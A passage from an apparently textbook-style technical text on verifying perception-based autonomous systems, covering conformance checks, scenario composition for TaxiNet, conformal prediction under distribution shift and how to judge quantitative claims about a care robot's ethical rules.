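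Another problem is that the theorem is meant for the most conservative version of the method, which uses the state with the lowest confidence, while the experiments report the median over all states. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with few data points have very low confidence and would lower the result for the whole system. But with a median of 0.78, nearly half the states could have a confidence below 0.78, and those may be the ones in which the agent crashes.

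Even the lowest per-state confidence can be too optimistic, because the method computes a separate posterior for each state, while the proof requires all the rows to lie within their intervals at once. If 100 states each have a confidence of 0.99, the confidence that all of them conform is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The published figures of 0.65 to 0.78 are useful for telling environments apart, but an engineer shouldn't use them as 1 − γ in the guarantee.

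The numbers also depend heavily on the size of the tiles. In a separate experiment, Peper and colleagues varied it and found:

| Tile width | Guaranteed probability of success | Conformance confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

The last row seems not to match the main results, which also used tiles of width 0.5 and the same confidence level for the intervals. In the main results, the guaranteed probability was between 0.69 and 0.84 for the ten starting positions listed, and the conformance confidence was at least 0.65. A different starting position might explain the difference in guaranteed probability, but the paper gives no reason for either discrepancy.

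The second case study is closer to a real perception problem. A car with a weak engine must swing back and forth to get up a hill, and a network estimates its position from noisy images. PRISM guaranteed success with a probability of 0.9991 from two starting states, but in both the car was already near the top and moving at or close to full speed. Peper and colleagues name scalability as the method's most obvious limitation, since nonlinear systems like this one need models that are either very large or very conservative. They also acknowledge that checking each state separately takes a lot of data.

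#### Checking the old model or building a new one

An engineer who has labelled data from the new environment could also use it to build a new model. The 30 misses in 200 trials at night give a 95% interval of about 10% to 21% for the miss rate. With both networks' error rates at their upper limits, the probability of a missing call is at most 1 − 0.793 × 0.910 = 0.28. This bound is high, but it is valid for the robot at night, whereas the conformance check would only show that the daytime claim does not carry over.

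The check has an advantage over rebuilding the model when there are too few new cases to build a useful one but enough to find a large shift. It may also save work if a regulator has already approved the original claim. Otherwise rebuilding looks better, since the model took only a few minutes to construct in both case studies.

A system can also fail the check and still be safe. If the perception component missed only 0.5% of cases in a new home, its miss rate would fall below the old interval, and conformance would be low even though perception had improved. The engineer has to look at whether the error rate rose or fell, as well as at the score.

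### Separate matrices for known conditions

If engineers know in advance which conditions the system will meet, they can measure the error rates in each one and leave only the order of the conditions unspecified. Watson and colleagues did this for TaxiNet. They built one confusion matrix from the bright images and another from the dark ones, and defined a scenario as 20 time steps in one kind of light.

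For each scenario, PRISM computes a summary with two parts. A matrix A gives the probability of going from each starting state to each final state without an error, and a vector b gives the probability of an error from each starting state. An error here means leaving the taxiway or turning too far. To put two scenarios in sequence, one multiplies:

A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second formula adds the probability of an error in the first scenario to the probability of completing that scenario without error and then making one in the second. Computing the summaries for both kinds of light took 80 seconds, and any sequence then needs only multiplication. PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios directly.

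The table gives the highest error probability over 40 steps for an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled rows use a single matrix for all the images, as in the original TaxiNet study. The pooled result is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for a dark one. An airport that relied on it might ban the system at noon, when it works fairly well, or allow it at dusk. Pooling also treats the light as if it were sampled again at every step, which is the same mistake as letting the blanket appear or disappear between two looks.

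#### Any order of conditions

Nobody can predict exactly when clouds will pass over an airport. Watson and colleagues therefore give a rule that bounds the error for every possible order. It needs a condition φ on where the system may start, such as "probably near the centre line", and two facts about each scenario:

1. From any start that satisfies φ, the probability of an error during the scenario is at most ε.
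2. If no error occurs, the system ends the scenario in a position that satisfies φ again.

Then the probability of at least one error in k scenarios, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. This bound has the same form as the total variation bound and comes from a similar argument, but here ε is the probability of an error rather than a difference between two models.

The care robot is a simple case because it starts each episode afresh, so the second fact holds automatically. Its failure rate is 0.088 by day and 0.19 by night, so ε is 0.19. The probability of at least one missing call in twelve episodes is therefore at most 0.92, whatever the mixture of day and night.

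φ is harder to find for a system that carries its position from one scenario to the next. Watson and colleagues choose a value for ε, define φ as the set of all starting states whose risk is at most ε in every scenario, and use a solver to check whether the second fact holds. If it doesn't, they try a higher ε.

| System and conditions | ε | Bound for one scenario | Bound for four |
|---|---|---|---|
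| TaxiNet, bright only | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TaxiNet, bright or dark | 0.306 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Model car, right turns and straights | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Model car, all segments | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.995 |

The model car is a simulated racing car from the F1Tenth competition that navigates by laser, and the conditions are the segments of its track. Its network and controller handle left turns badly. The bound for all segments is useless as a safety guarantee, but the designers can use it to see what to fix or which tracks to avoid.

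The bounds are loose. For one track with two right turns and two straights, the exact method gives an error probability of only 0.06 from a good start. Each bound also covers only starts that satisfy φ. This is why the TaxiNet rule gives 0.52 for two scenarios, less than the 0.551 in the earlier table, where the aircraft had up to a 10% chance of starting in a much worse position. Watson and colleagues advise taking the computed error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because their models greatly simplify the real systems.

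#### Conditions that nobody listed

The rule allows conditions to occur in an unpredictable order, but an expert has to list every condition in advance and supply a representative data set for each. TaxiNet's matrices for bright and dark images give no information about its error rates in snow, and its error rates at dusk may fall between those for bright and dark images or be higher than both. The light also has to stay the same for all 20 steps of a scenario. Watson and colleagues leave continuous shifts to future work.

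Some continuous shifts depend on a quantity that the system can measure while it runs. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses traffic density as an example. It trains a generative model on data from different densities. The model then produces synthetic data for the density the system observes, and a planner uses that data to set its safety margins. The care robot could do something similar with a light meter, but this would not help with changes that don't affect the measured quantity, such as a blanket in a well-lit room.

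*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) includes the sensor in the verified model, as a generator that can produce many images of the same state. The verification can then cover variation in appearance without averaging it into one row of error rates. But the guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the generator matches real scenes, so testers still have to compare its images with those from the deployment site.

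## Distribution shift and conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction's ranking argument also requires the calibration scores and the new reply's score to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, as with independent draws from one population. If replies in a new home are harder for the model to read, their scores rank among the highest too often, and the prediction sets miss the true label more often than the guarantee allows.

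### What breaks exchangeability

The simplest cause of distribution shift is a new group of users. If the testers collected replies in one care home and the robot moves to a region where people refuse less directly, its threshold may be too low. If only the frequency of refusals changes, the guarantee still holds as long as each class has its own threshold.

Hostile wording is worse because the speaker chooses it. Suppose a visitor who doesn't want anyone to be called finds a phrase that the language model always labels as a refusal by the resident. The phrase may be so rare in the calibration population that it hardly affects average coverage, but the visitor can use it every time, and the prediction set will then always miss the true label.

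A provider can also update the language model. The residents then speak exactly as before, but the same reply gets a different score.

Finally, the robot's own actions affect what it hears next. Calibrating on whole runs, as Ren and colleagues do, accounts for this only if the robot behaves in use as it did during calibration. If engineers later make it check more often, a resident who has already answered three times may say "oh, do what you like", and the calibration runs may contain few such replies.

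### How much coverage language models lose

The largest measured losses come from changing how a model runs. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models with 12 combinations of quantization and temperature settings. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature controls how strongly the model's probabilities concentrate on its most likely answer.

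The target was 90% coverage on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, with the model running at 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5. Thresholds calibrated with the same settings gave 90.2% coverage. Thresholds from the other 11 combinations of settings gave 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The trained models and the distribution of questions did not change.

A short calculation shows how temperature can do this. Suppose the resident says "Oh, don't bother yourself", meaning no, and at temperature 1 the model gives consent a probability of 0.75 and refusal 0.25. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. With a threshold of 0.80, a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set:

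| Temperature | Probability of refusal | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.37 | consent, refusal |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | consent, refusal |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | consent |

At a temperature of 0.5, the robot no longer checks and calls for help against the resident's wishes. The model's most likely answer is the same at all three temperatures, so an accuracy test would not detect the change.

The effect on coverage differed between models and datasets. Some combinations lost little and others gained some, so there is no standard correction. Larger models might lose less, but the arithmetic in the table is the same for a model of any size.

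Further training can also make a threshold out of date. *Continual Calibration*, an April 2026 study of repeated fine-tuning, found that coverage can collapse before accuracy does, and that a new threshold can restore coverage.

After a model update, the testers can compute a new threshold without labelling any more data. The update doesn't change what the residents in the calibration set meant, so the testers can run the new model on the same replies and recompute the scores. But they need to know that the model has changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends fixing the provider and the model version, and rerunning a fixed audit set whenever the version, numerical precision or decoding settings change. Users of a provider's online service usually can't control the precision, so regular audits matter more for them.

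If the engineers can list the possible settings in advance, they can compute a threshold for each one and always use the highest, a method Doula and Mühlhäuser call max-threshold calibration. The guarantee then holds for every setting on the list, so the engineers can put the error level directly into the probabilistic model. However, the robot has to check more replies.

Changes in the input have had milder effects in some tests. In *Green SARC* (2026), a study of cost control for AI agents, forecasts calibrated on short conversations with language models covered 98.8% of cases in long ones, against a target of 90%. This excess coverage is safe, but it would make a care robot trouble people more often than necessary. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested the detection of false statements by language models. When the mix of subpopulations changed, the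 standard method came close to its target on average, but its results varied more than the adapted method's.

Wang, Luo and colleagues tested their translator, which converts instructions into temporal logic, on instructions that differed in complexity from the calibration set. They also added a filter that rejects unfamiliar instructions before translation. It measures how far an instruction's embedding (a list of numbers representing its meaning) is from the embeddings of known instructions, and rejects the instruction if it ranks among the most distant 5%.

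| Calibrated on | Used on | Wrong formulas accepted, no filter | With filter | Rejected by filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Most complex | 12.3% | 7.6% | 25.3% |
| Most complex | Medium | 15.1% | 15.1% | 2.6% |

Much of the excess over the 10% budget probably isn't due to the shift, because the same two thresholds let through wrong formulas for 12.5% and 13.7% of instructions even without any change in complexity. The filter flagged the most complex instructions as unusual, but the medium ones were too similar to the known instructions to stand out. Its guarantee limits only how often it rejects familiar instructions, not how many unfamiliar ones it catches.

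### Weighting the calibration examples

If engineers know how the population has changed, they can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new one. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use the likelihood ratio as the weight:

w(x) = probability of x in the new population / probability of x in the old population

For a new reply x, calibration reply i then gets the share

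pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

The new reply's share, w(x) divided by the same total, is assigned to a score of infinity because its true score is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score for which the shares of all scores up to and including it sum to at least 1 − ε, where ε is the error level. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

Suppose one reply in ten was indirect in the old population and one in two is indirect in the new home, with the same wordings within each kind. The ratio is 0.5/0.9 for direct replies and 0.5/0.1 for indirect ones. Only their relative size matters, so the weights can be 1 and 9. With 180 direct and 20 indirect calibration replies, the total weight for a new indirect reply is

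180 × 1 + 20 × 9 + 9 = 369

At a 5% error level, scores above the threshold can have a total weight of at most 0.05 × 369 = 18.45. The new reply accounts for 9 of this, which leaves room for one indirect reply or nine direct ones. Without weights, nine replies of either kind could lie above the threshold. If all nine were indirect, the sets would miss the true label for nearly half of the indirect replies.

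Weighting reduces the effective size of the calibration set, which is commonly estimated as (Σw)² / Σw². Here the testers labelled 200 replies, but the effective size is only 360² / 1,800 = 72. If the set had only 18 direct and 2 indirect replies, a new indirect reply would carry 9/45, or 20%, of the total weight. This exceeds the 5% error level, so the threshold would be infinite and the robot would have to check every indirect reply.

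Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the data, so they knew the true weights. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases against a target of 90%, and the weighted version covered 90.8%.

The guarantee requires a known likelihood ratio, and a given input must have the same chance of each label as before. If "I'm fine, love" usually meant no in the old home and usually means yes in the new one, these weights cannot correct for the change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, gives a version for label shift that weights by class instead.

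The ratio is hard to estimate for text. The usual method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of being new, the estimated ratio is c / (1 − c), adjusted for the number of examples from each population. The classifier needs no labels for what the new residents meant. But Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider such estimates infeasible on raw prompts because the space of possible texts is too large.

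They train the classifier on embeddings instead, which typically have 384 to 1,024 numbers. Even then, a new prompt can get such a large weight that its prediction set contains every label. To prevent this, they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. They report that coverage on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, is more reliable than with the standard method.

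Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply weighting to temporal logic in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*. Their system learns an STL formula from labelled trajectories, not from language, and uses it to classify new ones, for example to tell whether a vessel is behaving normally. The coverage guarantee assumes the true likelihood ratio is known, but they estimate it from distances to nearby trajectories and clip extreme values.

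Their threshold also leaves out the new trajectory's own weight, so it is always finite, even for a trajectory unlike any in the calibration set. In that case, Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem would require the prediction set to include both labels. In the experiments, the researchers first refined the formula with data from the new conditions, and weighted and ordinary conformal prediction then gave nearly the same results. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the weighting itself can repair a shift.

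When the ratio is known, a model checker can use the result. An engineer who calibrates on refusals, with the likelihood ratio for refusals, can enter the 5% error level in that row of the care robot's model:

```
[] step=1 & set=0 & wish=2 -> 0.05:(set'=1) + 0.95:(set'=3);
```

In the worst case, the other 95% of sets contain both labels. If a person always picks the correct label from those sets, the robot calls despite a refusal with probability at most 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.048. If the ratio is estimated, the 5% is an assumption, and the engineer should report it as one.

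### Bounding the loss when the ratio is unknown

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, take a different approach and prove how much coverage an arbitrary shift can cost. The engineer chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration example before seeing the data. The loss of coverage is then at most

Σ wᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

Z is the sequence of calibration examples followed by the new example, and Zⁱ is Z with example i and the new example swapped. The total variation distance d(Z, Zⁱ) measures how much this swap changes the distribution of the sequence. If the examples are independent, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of example i and the new example.

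Suppose the testers have 99 replies from last year, at a distance of 0.10 from today's replies, and 99 from last month, at a distance of 0.01. With equal weights, the loss is at most

(99 × 0.20 + 99 × 0.02) / 199 = 0.109

If the old replies get a weight of 0.1, it is at most

(9.9 × 0.20 + 99 × 0.02) / 109.9 = 0.036

A 95% target therefore still gives at least 91.4% coverage. If nothing has changed, the 95% guarantee holds whatever weights the engineer chose, but a wrong likelihood ratio can reduce coverage even without a change.

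Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter bound that compares only the distributions of the scores. If residents start talking about different grandchildren but the language model interprets their wishes equally well, the scores have the same distribution and no coverage is lost.

The engineer could add the bound to the error level and use 0.05 + 0.036 = 0.086 as the probability of a missing label. But estimating the distance requires labels from the new population, as Lin and colleagues point out. The bound is therefore most useful for choosing weights, such as larger ones for recent replies, and for working out how much a suspected shift could reduce coverage.

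### Protection against every shift of a given size

An engineer can also set a limit on the shift and calibrate more strictly to allow for it. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, developed this method for f-divergences, a family of measures of how far one distribution is from another. For a divergence f, a maximum shift ρ and a coverage β in the old conditions, the lowest possible coverage in the new ones is

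g(β) = the smallest z with β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ

To get 95% coverage after the shift, the engineer finds the β for which g(β) = 0.95 and calibrates at level β, with a small allowance for the size of the calibration set.

The formula is simplest for total variation distance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives it as

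g(β) = max(0, β − δ)

where δ is the largest distance allowed. To keep 95% coverage under any shift of up to 0.03, the engineer calibrates at 98%, which takes at least 49 examples. For a shift of 0.05, the level would have to be 100%, and the only safe set would contain every label.

The chi-squared divergence, with f(t) = ½(t − 1)², gives

g(β) = β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

A divergence limit of ρ = 0.01 requires calibrating at 97.3%, and ρ = 0.1 at 99.1%. The level never reaches 100%, but no limit covers a reply that was impossible in the old population and is possible in the new one, such as a phrase a visitor invents, because the divergence is then infinite. Total variation does allow for such replies. If 3% of replies become hostile and the rest stay the same, the distance is at most 0.03. The guarantee still holds only on average over homes, because the distance may be close to 1 in a home where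 the visitor answers every time.

These guarantees require a value for the size of the shift, and Cauchois and colleagues describe their own way of estimating it as "still heuristic". *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates changes in the inputs from changes in how inputs relate to outputs, which allows smaller prediction sets. For agents that act over many steps, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) bounds the shift in the distribution of whole trajectories, so an engineer doesn't need a separate bound for each step.

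Within its limit, this method suits a model checker well. Suppose the engineer calibrates the refusals at 98%. For a shift of size δ among refusals, the robot calls against a refusal with probability at most

0.96 × (0.02 + δ)

It therefore satisfies `P<=0.05` for any shift up to about 0.032. The engineer can report that tolerance with the result, so readers know the claim doesn't apply to a new home that differs by more.

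### Adjusting the threshold during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the shift at all. Their method changes the error level after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the level used at step t, and γ is the step size. The value of errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true label and 0 otherwise.

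With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, a miss on the first reply changes the level to

0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055

The lower level raises the threshold, so more labels enter the next set. Each success then raises the level by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so nine successes in a row return it to 0.10.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of stock-market volatility. A fixed level failed badly for some shares during periods such as the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to its 90% target over two-year windows. In *Green SARC*, the adaptive method brought coverage on long conversations from 98.8% back to 90.0%.

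The guarantee covers the share of misses over T predictions. It differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

which is 19/T for these settings. After 1,900 replies, the miss rate is at most 0.11. After 12 replies, the bound is 0.10 + 1.58, which is no limit at all because a rate cannot exceed 1. A robot that hears one reply in each of twelve episodes a year would need nearly 16 years before the bound limited its miss rate to 20%.

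Misses can cluster even when the long-run average is perfect. All of them could fall in one week, or on refusals, if refusals make up less than 10% of replies. A model checker needs a probability that holds for each step from a given state, which the long-run average does not provide. An engineer could add αₜ to the model as a variable, but the model would then need the probability of a miss at each value of αₜ in the new home, which is unknown.

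Newer versions improve the method but don't remove this problem. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives results for shorter periods, but the result relating its levels to the best level at each step assumes that the scores vary smoothly. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) combines adaptive levels with weights based on a prompt's features, but its long-run guarantee is still the one from Gibbs and Candès.

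The care robot also has trouble detecting its misses. A volatility forecaster receives the true value the next day, but a robot that misreads a consent as a clear refusal makes no call and may never receive a correction. Asking a person about doubtful replies doesn't reveal these misses, because the robot asks when the set contains both labels, and such a set always includes the true one.

If the robot counts every reply without a complaint as a success, the method makes coverage worse. If nobody complains, the level rises by 0.005 after each reply and reaches 1 after 180 replies, at which point the set no longer has to contain the correct label. If residents report a random half of the misses, the method holds the reported miss rate at 10%, but the true rate settles near 20%.

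A person could instead review a random sample of the robot's conversations, including those where it seemed certain, and the robot could update its level only from these. Reviewing one reply in ten would make the adjustment ten times slower. But the reviewed replies are labelled examples from the robot's present home, so with enough of them the engineer can also compute a new fixed threshold for each class. As long as conditions then stay the same, these thresholds give an error level for each row of the model, which the adaptive method cannot do.

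## Judging a quantitative claim about ethical behaviour

A reviewer can't check the claim "This agent violates the requirement in fewer than 10% of cases" until the engineer says which figure it refers to. The care robot's figure of 0.088 seems to support the claim, but the probability that a resident who wants help gets no call has also come out as 0.059, 0.160, 0.19 and 0.67, depending on the robot's design, the size of the test set, the time of day and the period covered.

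### What the claim should contain

A claim that a reviewer can check has six parts:

1. Requirement: the formula, its meaning in words, and who decided which test cases count as distress or consent.
2. Conditions: the people, places, lighting and software versions that the claim covers.
3. Horizon: one episode, a year or some other period.
4. Data: how many independent cases lie behind each error rate, and how the testers chose them.
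5. Confidence level: how often this way of testing would produce a limit that is high enough.
6. Evidence that the conditions hold: labelled cases from the place of use, and a plan to collect more after any change.

The conditions are the part of a claim that engineers are most tempted to leave vague. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, tested a robot that hands objects to people. They argue that such an experiment can only estimate a "success rate within some set of constraints", and that the constraints are part of the evidence. Their own constraints were narrow, since they tested only ten adult volunteers, eight of whom worked in or studied robotics, and each practised until they had completed three handovers in a row.

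If the engineer estimated the final probability by simulation, the data should also include the number of runs. Watson and colleagues note that simulation takes less computing than probabilistic model checking but gives a different kind of guarantee, and that it does not suit models with nondeterministic choices.

The table applies the first five parts to the care robot. Every upper limit has 95% confidence. "No call" means a resident in distress who wants help gets no call, and "unwanted call" means the robot calls despite a refusal.

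| Requirement broken | Conditions | Horizon | Test cases | At measured or assumed rates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No call | Day | One episode | 200 of distress, 200 consents | 0.088 | 0.160 |
| No call | Day | Twelve episodes | Same | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| No call | Day | One episode | 20 residents filmed ten times each, 200 consents | 0.088 | 0.32 |
| No call | Night | One episode | 200 of distress at night, 200 consents | 0.19 | 0.28 |
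| No call | Night | Twelve episodes | Same | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| No call | Resident always under a blanket, robot looks twice | One episode | None | 0.141 | None |
| No call | Day, a person settles doubtful replies | One episode | None | 0.059 | None |
| Unwanted call | Day | One episode | 200 of distress, 200 refusals | 0.029 | 0.063 |
| Unwanted call | Day, a person settles doubtful replies | One episode | None | 0.010 | None |

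The limits for twelve episodes assume that episodes are independent. By day, for example, the limit is 1 − 0.840¹² = 0.88. The limit for unwanted calls uses 6.4%, the upper end of the 95% interval for 6 misread refusals in 200.

The only upper limit below 10% is the one for unwanted calls, so the engineer's sentence is unsupported for missing calls. The engineer can avoid assuming that the two networks err independently by adding their upper limits, which gives 0.077 + 0.090 = 0.167. The strongest claim that the data allow is then:

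> During the day, among residents like those tested, a person in distress who wants help gets no call in at most 17% of episodes, and a person who declines help gets an unwanted call in at most 7%. We are at least 92.5% confident that both limits hold, based on 200 independent cases for each of three error rates.

The confidence is 92.5% because each of the three error rates has a 2.5% chance of exceeding its upper limit. The claim still lacks its sixth part, which is evidence that any particular home resembles the test conditions.

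### Who decides what counts as distress

Better statistics can't determine what the labels mean. Researchers often call the rules they write for care robots SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. In a common example from a nursing home, a user asks the robot to open the curtains. The robot opens them unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why. But if the undressed user is highly distressed, it opens them.

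Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this rule into logic:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The robot's sensing supplies the values of a (the user asks), d (the user is dressed) and h (the user is highly distressed). The logic then determines which obligations apply: to open the curtains (o), keep them closed (n) or explain (s). A program can check this reasoning, but a person has to decide what counts as being dressed.

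Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, let the user decide what counts as being dressed. The user gives each kind of garment a score from 0 to 1 and sets a threshold. In their example a dress scores 1, nightwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a top 0.4, and the threshold is 0.8. Someone in a nightgown therefore counts as dressed for this user, but not for a user with the same scores and a threshold of 0.9. If a camera reports "dressed" for everyone in a nightgown, all those reports are right by the first user's definition and wrong by the second's.

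Assadi and Inverardi also argue that ethical terms call for degrees of possibility, not probabilities. In winter a person is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but socks do much less to make someone dressed. Assadi and Inverardi are right about the meaning of "dressed", but the robot's designers still need error rates, because the camera can misjudge how dressed someone is and the robot must either open the curtains or leave them closed.

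Disagreement over labels can change the care robot's result more than sampling error does. Suppose a nurse labelled the 200 test cases of distress, and the perception component missed 8 of them. A resident's daughter says her mother goes silent when distressed, and she adds 40 such cases, of which the component missed 30. The miss rate rises from 4% to 38 / 240 = 15.8%, and the probability of a missing call rises from 0.088 to 0.20. More test cases would narrow the interval around each figure but would not remove the difference between the two. The engineer should report both, or say whose definition of distress they used and why.

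Experts can even disagree about what a consent rule protects. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, asked four researchers to review their rules for a rehabilitation robot. One rule forbids the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. One expert considered this a legal requirement, while two thought it protects the patient's autonomy. This disagreement could affect how testers label cases. If a patient signed a form last year but objects today, a tester concerned with the law may need to know whether the form is still valid, while a tester concerned with autonomy would record a refusal.

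### Errors that fall mostly on a few people

An average error rate can hide a group for whom the robot hardly works. Suppose one resident in ten has slurred speech after a stroke:

| Residents | Share | Consent read as refusal | Gets no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear speech | 90% | 2% | 0.059 |
| Slurred speech | 10% | 32% | 0.347 |
| All | 100% | 5% | 0.088 |

The average satisfies `P<=0.1`, but residents with slurred speech get no call in about a third of the episodes in which they want one. An update could make the result for these residents worse while improving the average. If the misreading rate fell to 1% for clear speech and rose to 37% for slurred speech, the average rate would drop from 5% to 4.6%.

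The handover experiment is a small real example of uneven errors. The robot let go of the object only when its sensors detected that the person was looking, had a hand in the right place and was pulling. Ten volunteers each tried ten times. Four succeeded every time, and one succeeded only six times. If everyone had the same chance of success, a spread this wide would occur roughly one time in twenty, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

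In the most common failure, which occurred in seven of the tests, the pressure sensor did not register the pull. Webster and colleagues attribute all seven cases to people who pulled more gently. None of the volunteers had a disability that would affect the task. Frail people may well pull more gently still, so the success rate for the people who most need such a robot could be lower than the measured 88%.

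If the engineer knows the relevant groups and leaves group membership open in the model, as with the blanket, `Pmax` returns 0.347, the rate for the worst-off group. But each group needs enough test cases, as rare classes do in conformal prediction. If only 20 of the 200 test consents came from people with slurred speech and the language model misread 6 of them, the 95% interval for that group's error rate would run from 12% to 54%. The testers also have to think of the group, and they may have no record of who belongs to it.

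### Rules that allow the wrong conduct

A robot can have a violation rate of zero and still act badly if the requirement is wrong. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a home-care robot that had to call emergency support within four minutes of finding someone on the floor, unless the person did not assent. An unconscious person can't assent, so a robot that followed the rule would leave them without help.

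Calinescu and colleagues found this fault with a formal method that checks whether a set of rules still allows the robot to serve its purpose. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool for such checks, intended for lawyers, ethicists and philosophers who may lack technical expertise. The corrected rule forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot must then detect responsiveness, which adds another error rate to the model. If it mistakes 5% of unconscious people for responsive ones, it still won't make the call for those people under the corrected rule.

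The rules can also conflict. One requires the robot to call within two minutes of a smoke alarm, and the other forbids a call when someone on the floor has just declined help. If both apply, any robot would break one of them, so a violation rate above zero is not always the robot's fault.

*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, which requires, among other conditions, that a bad consequence not be the means to a good one. The designers had given the lights a small negative value because they use electricity. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the program treated the evacuation as relying on a bad consequence and ruled it out.

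Dennis and Fisher propose checking both that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, as this one did, and that it does the right thing in specific scenarios, such as evacuating whenever there is a fire, day or night. The second check would have exposed the fault. Some researchers hold that a system is correct once the people affected have approved an explicit list of its values, but Dennis and Fisher reply that many people would have approved this system's list without noticing the problem.

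The rehabilitation robot shows why a perfect score on the first kind is not enough. De Sanctis and colleagues gave it nine rules, and its software chose the expected actions in all 750 randomly generated situations they tested. One rule covers a patient who stops exercising after too few repetitions. The robot first encourages the patient, and considers physical problems only if it has already done so. It would therefore tell an injured patient to carry on, as the rule requires. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid suspending sessions when patients merely lack motivation, and they say that the robot's other software should handle severe problems.

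A reviewer should therefore ask for the list of scenarios as well as the failure rate, and add scenarios of their own, although no list is complete. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a set of rules is sufficient, and that stakeholders may never agree on one, in which case they regard cancelling the project as a good outcome.

### Strong assumptions that engineers can test

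Dennis and Fisher also say that verifying systems that learn their ethics from data raises the same problems as verifying other machine learning, where probabilistic results rest on "quite strong (probabilistic) assumptions". The care robot's rule is not learned, but its perception component and language model are, so the objection applies to the robot's figure of 0.088. This objection is about whether the number is right, so it differs from the objection that a number is inappropriate because a duty is not a rate.

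Research on SLEEC rules mostly avoids such assumptions by leaving out perception errors. Troquard and colleagues take the sensed values as given. Calinescu and colleagues describe a compliance check on a design model of the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues fed the 750 situations directly into their software to keep the robot's perception from influencing them. These results are valuable for the decision core, but like Ethan's proof, they do not show how often the robot acts on a false belief.

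The best reply to Dennis and Fisher is that engineers can test an assumption once they have stated it:

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| Two looks fail independently | Count how often a second look fails after a first miss |
| The home resembles the tests | Label new cases from the home and compare the error rates |
| People agree on what distress is | Have a second person label the same cases |
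| The language model has not changed | Rerun a fixed set of replies and compare the answers |
| A person settles doubtful replies correctly | Ask the resident afterwards |

This reply has limits, because some tests need more cases than anyone can collect, and a home that matches the tests today may change next month. Engineers also can't look for an assumption they don't know they have made, although an experiment with the real robot may reveal it.

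### Predictions compared with real robots

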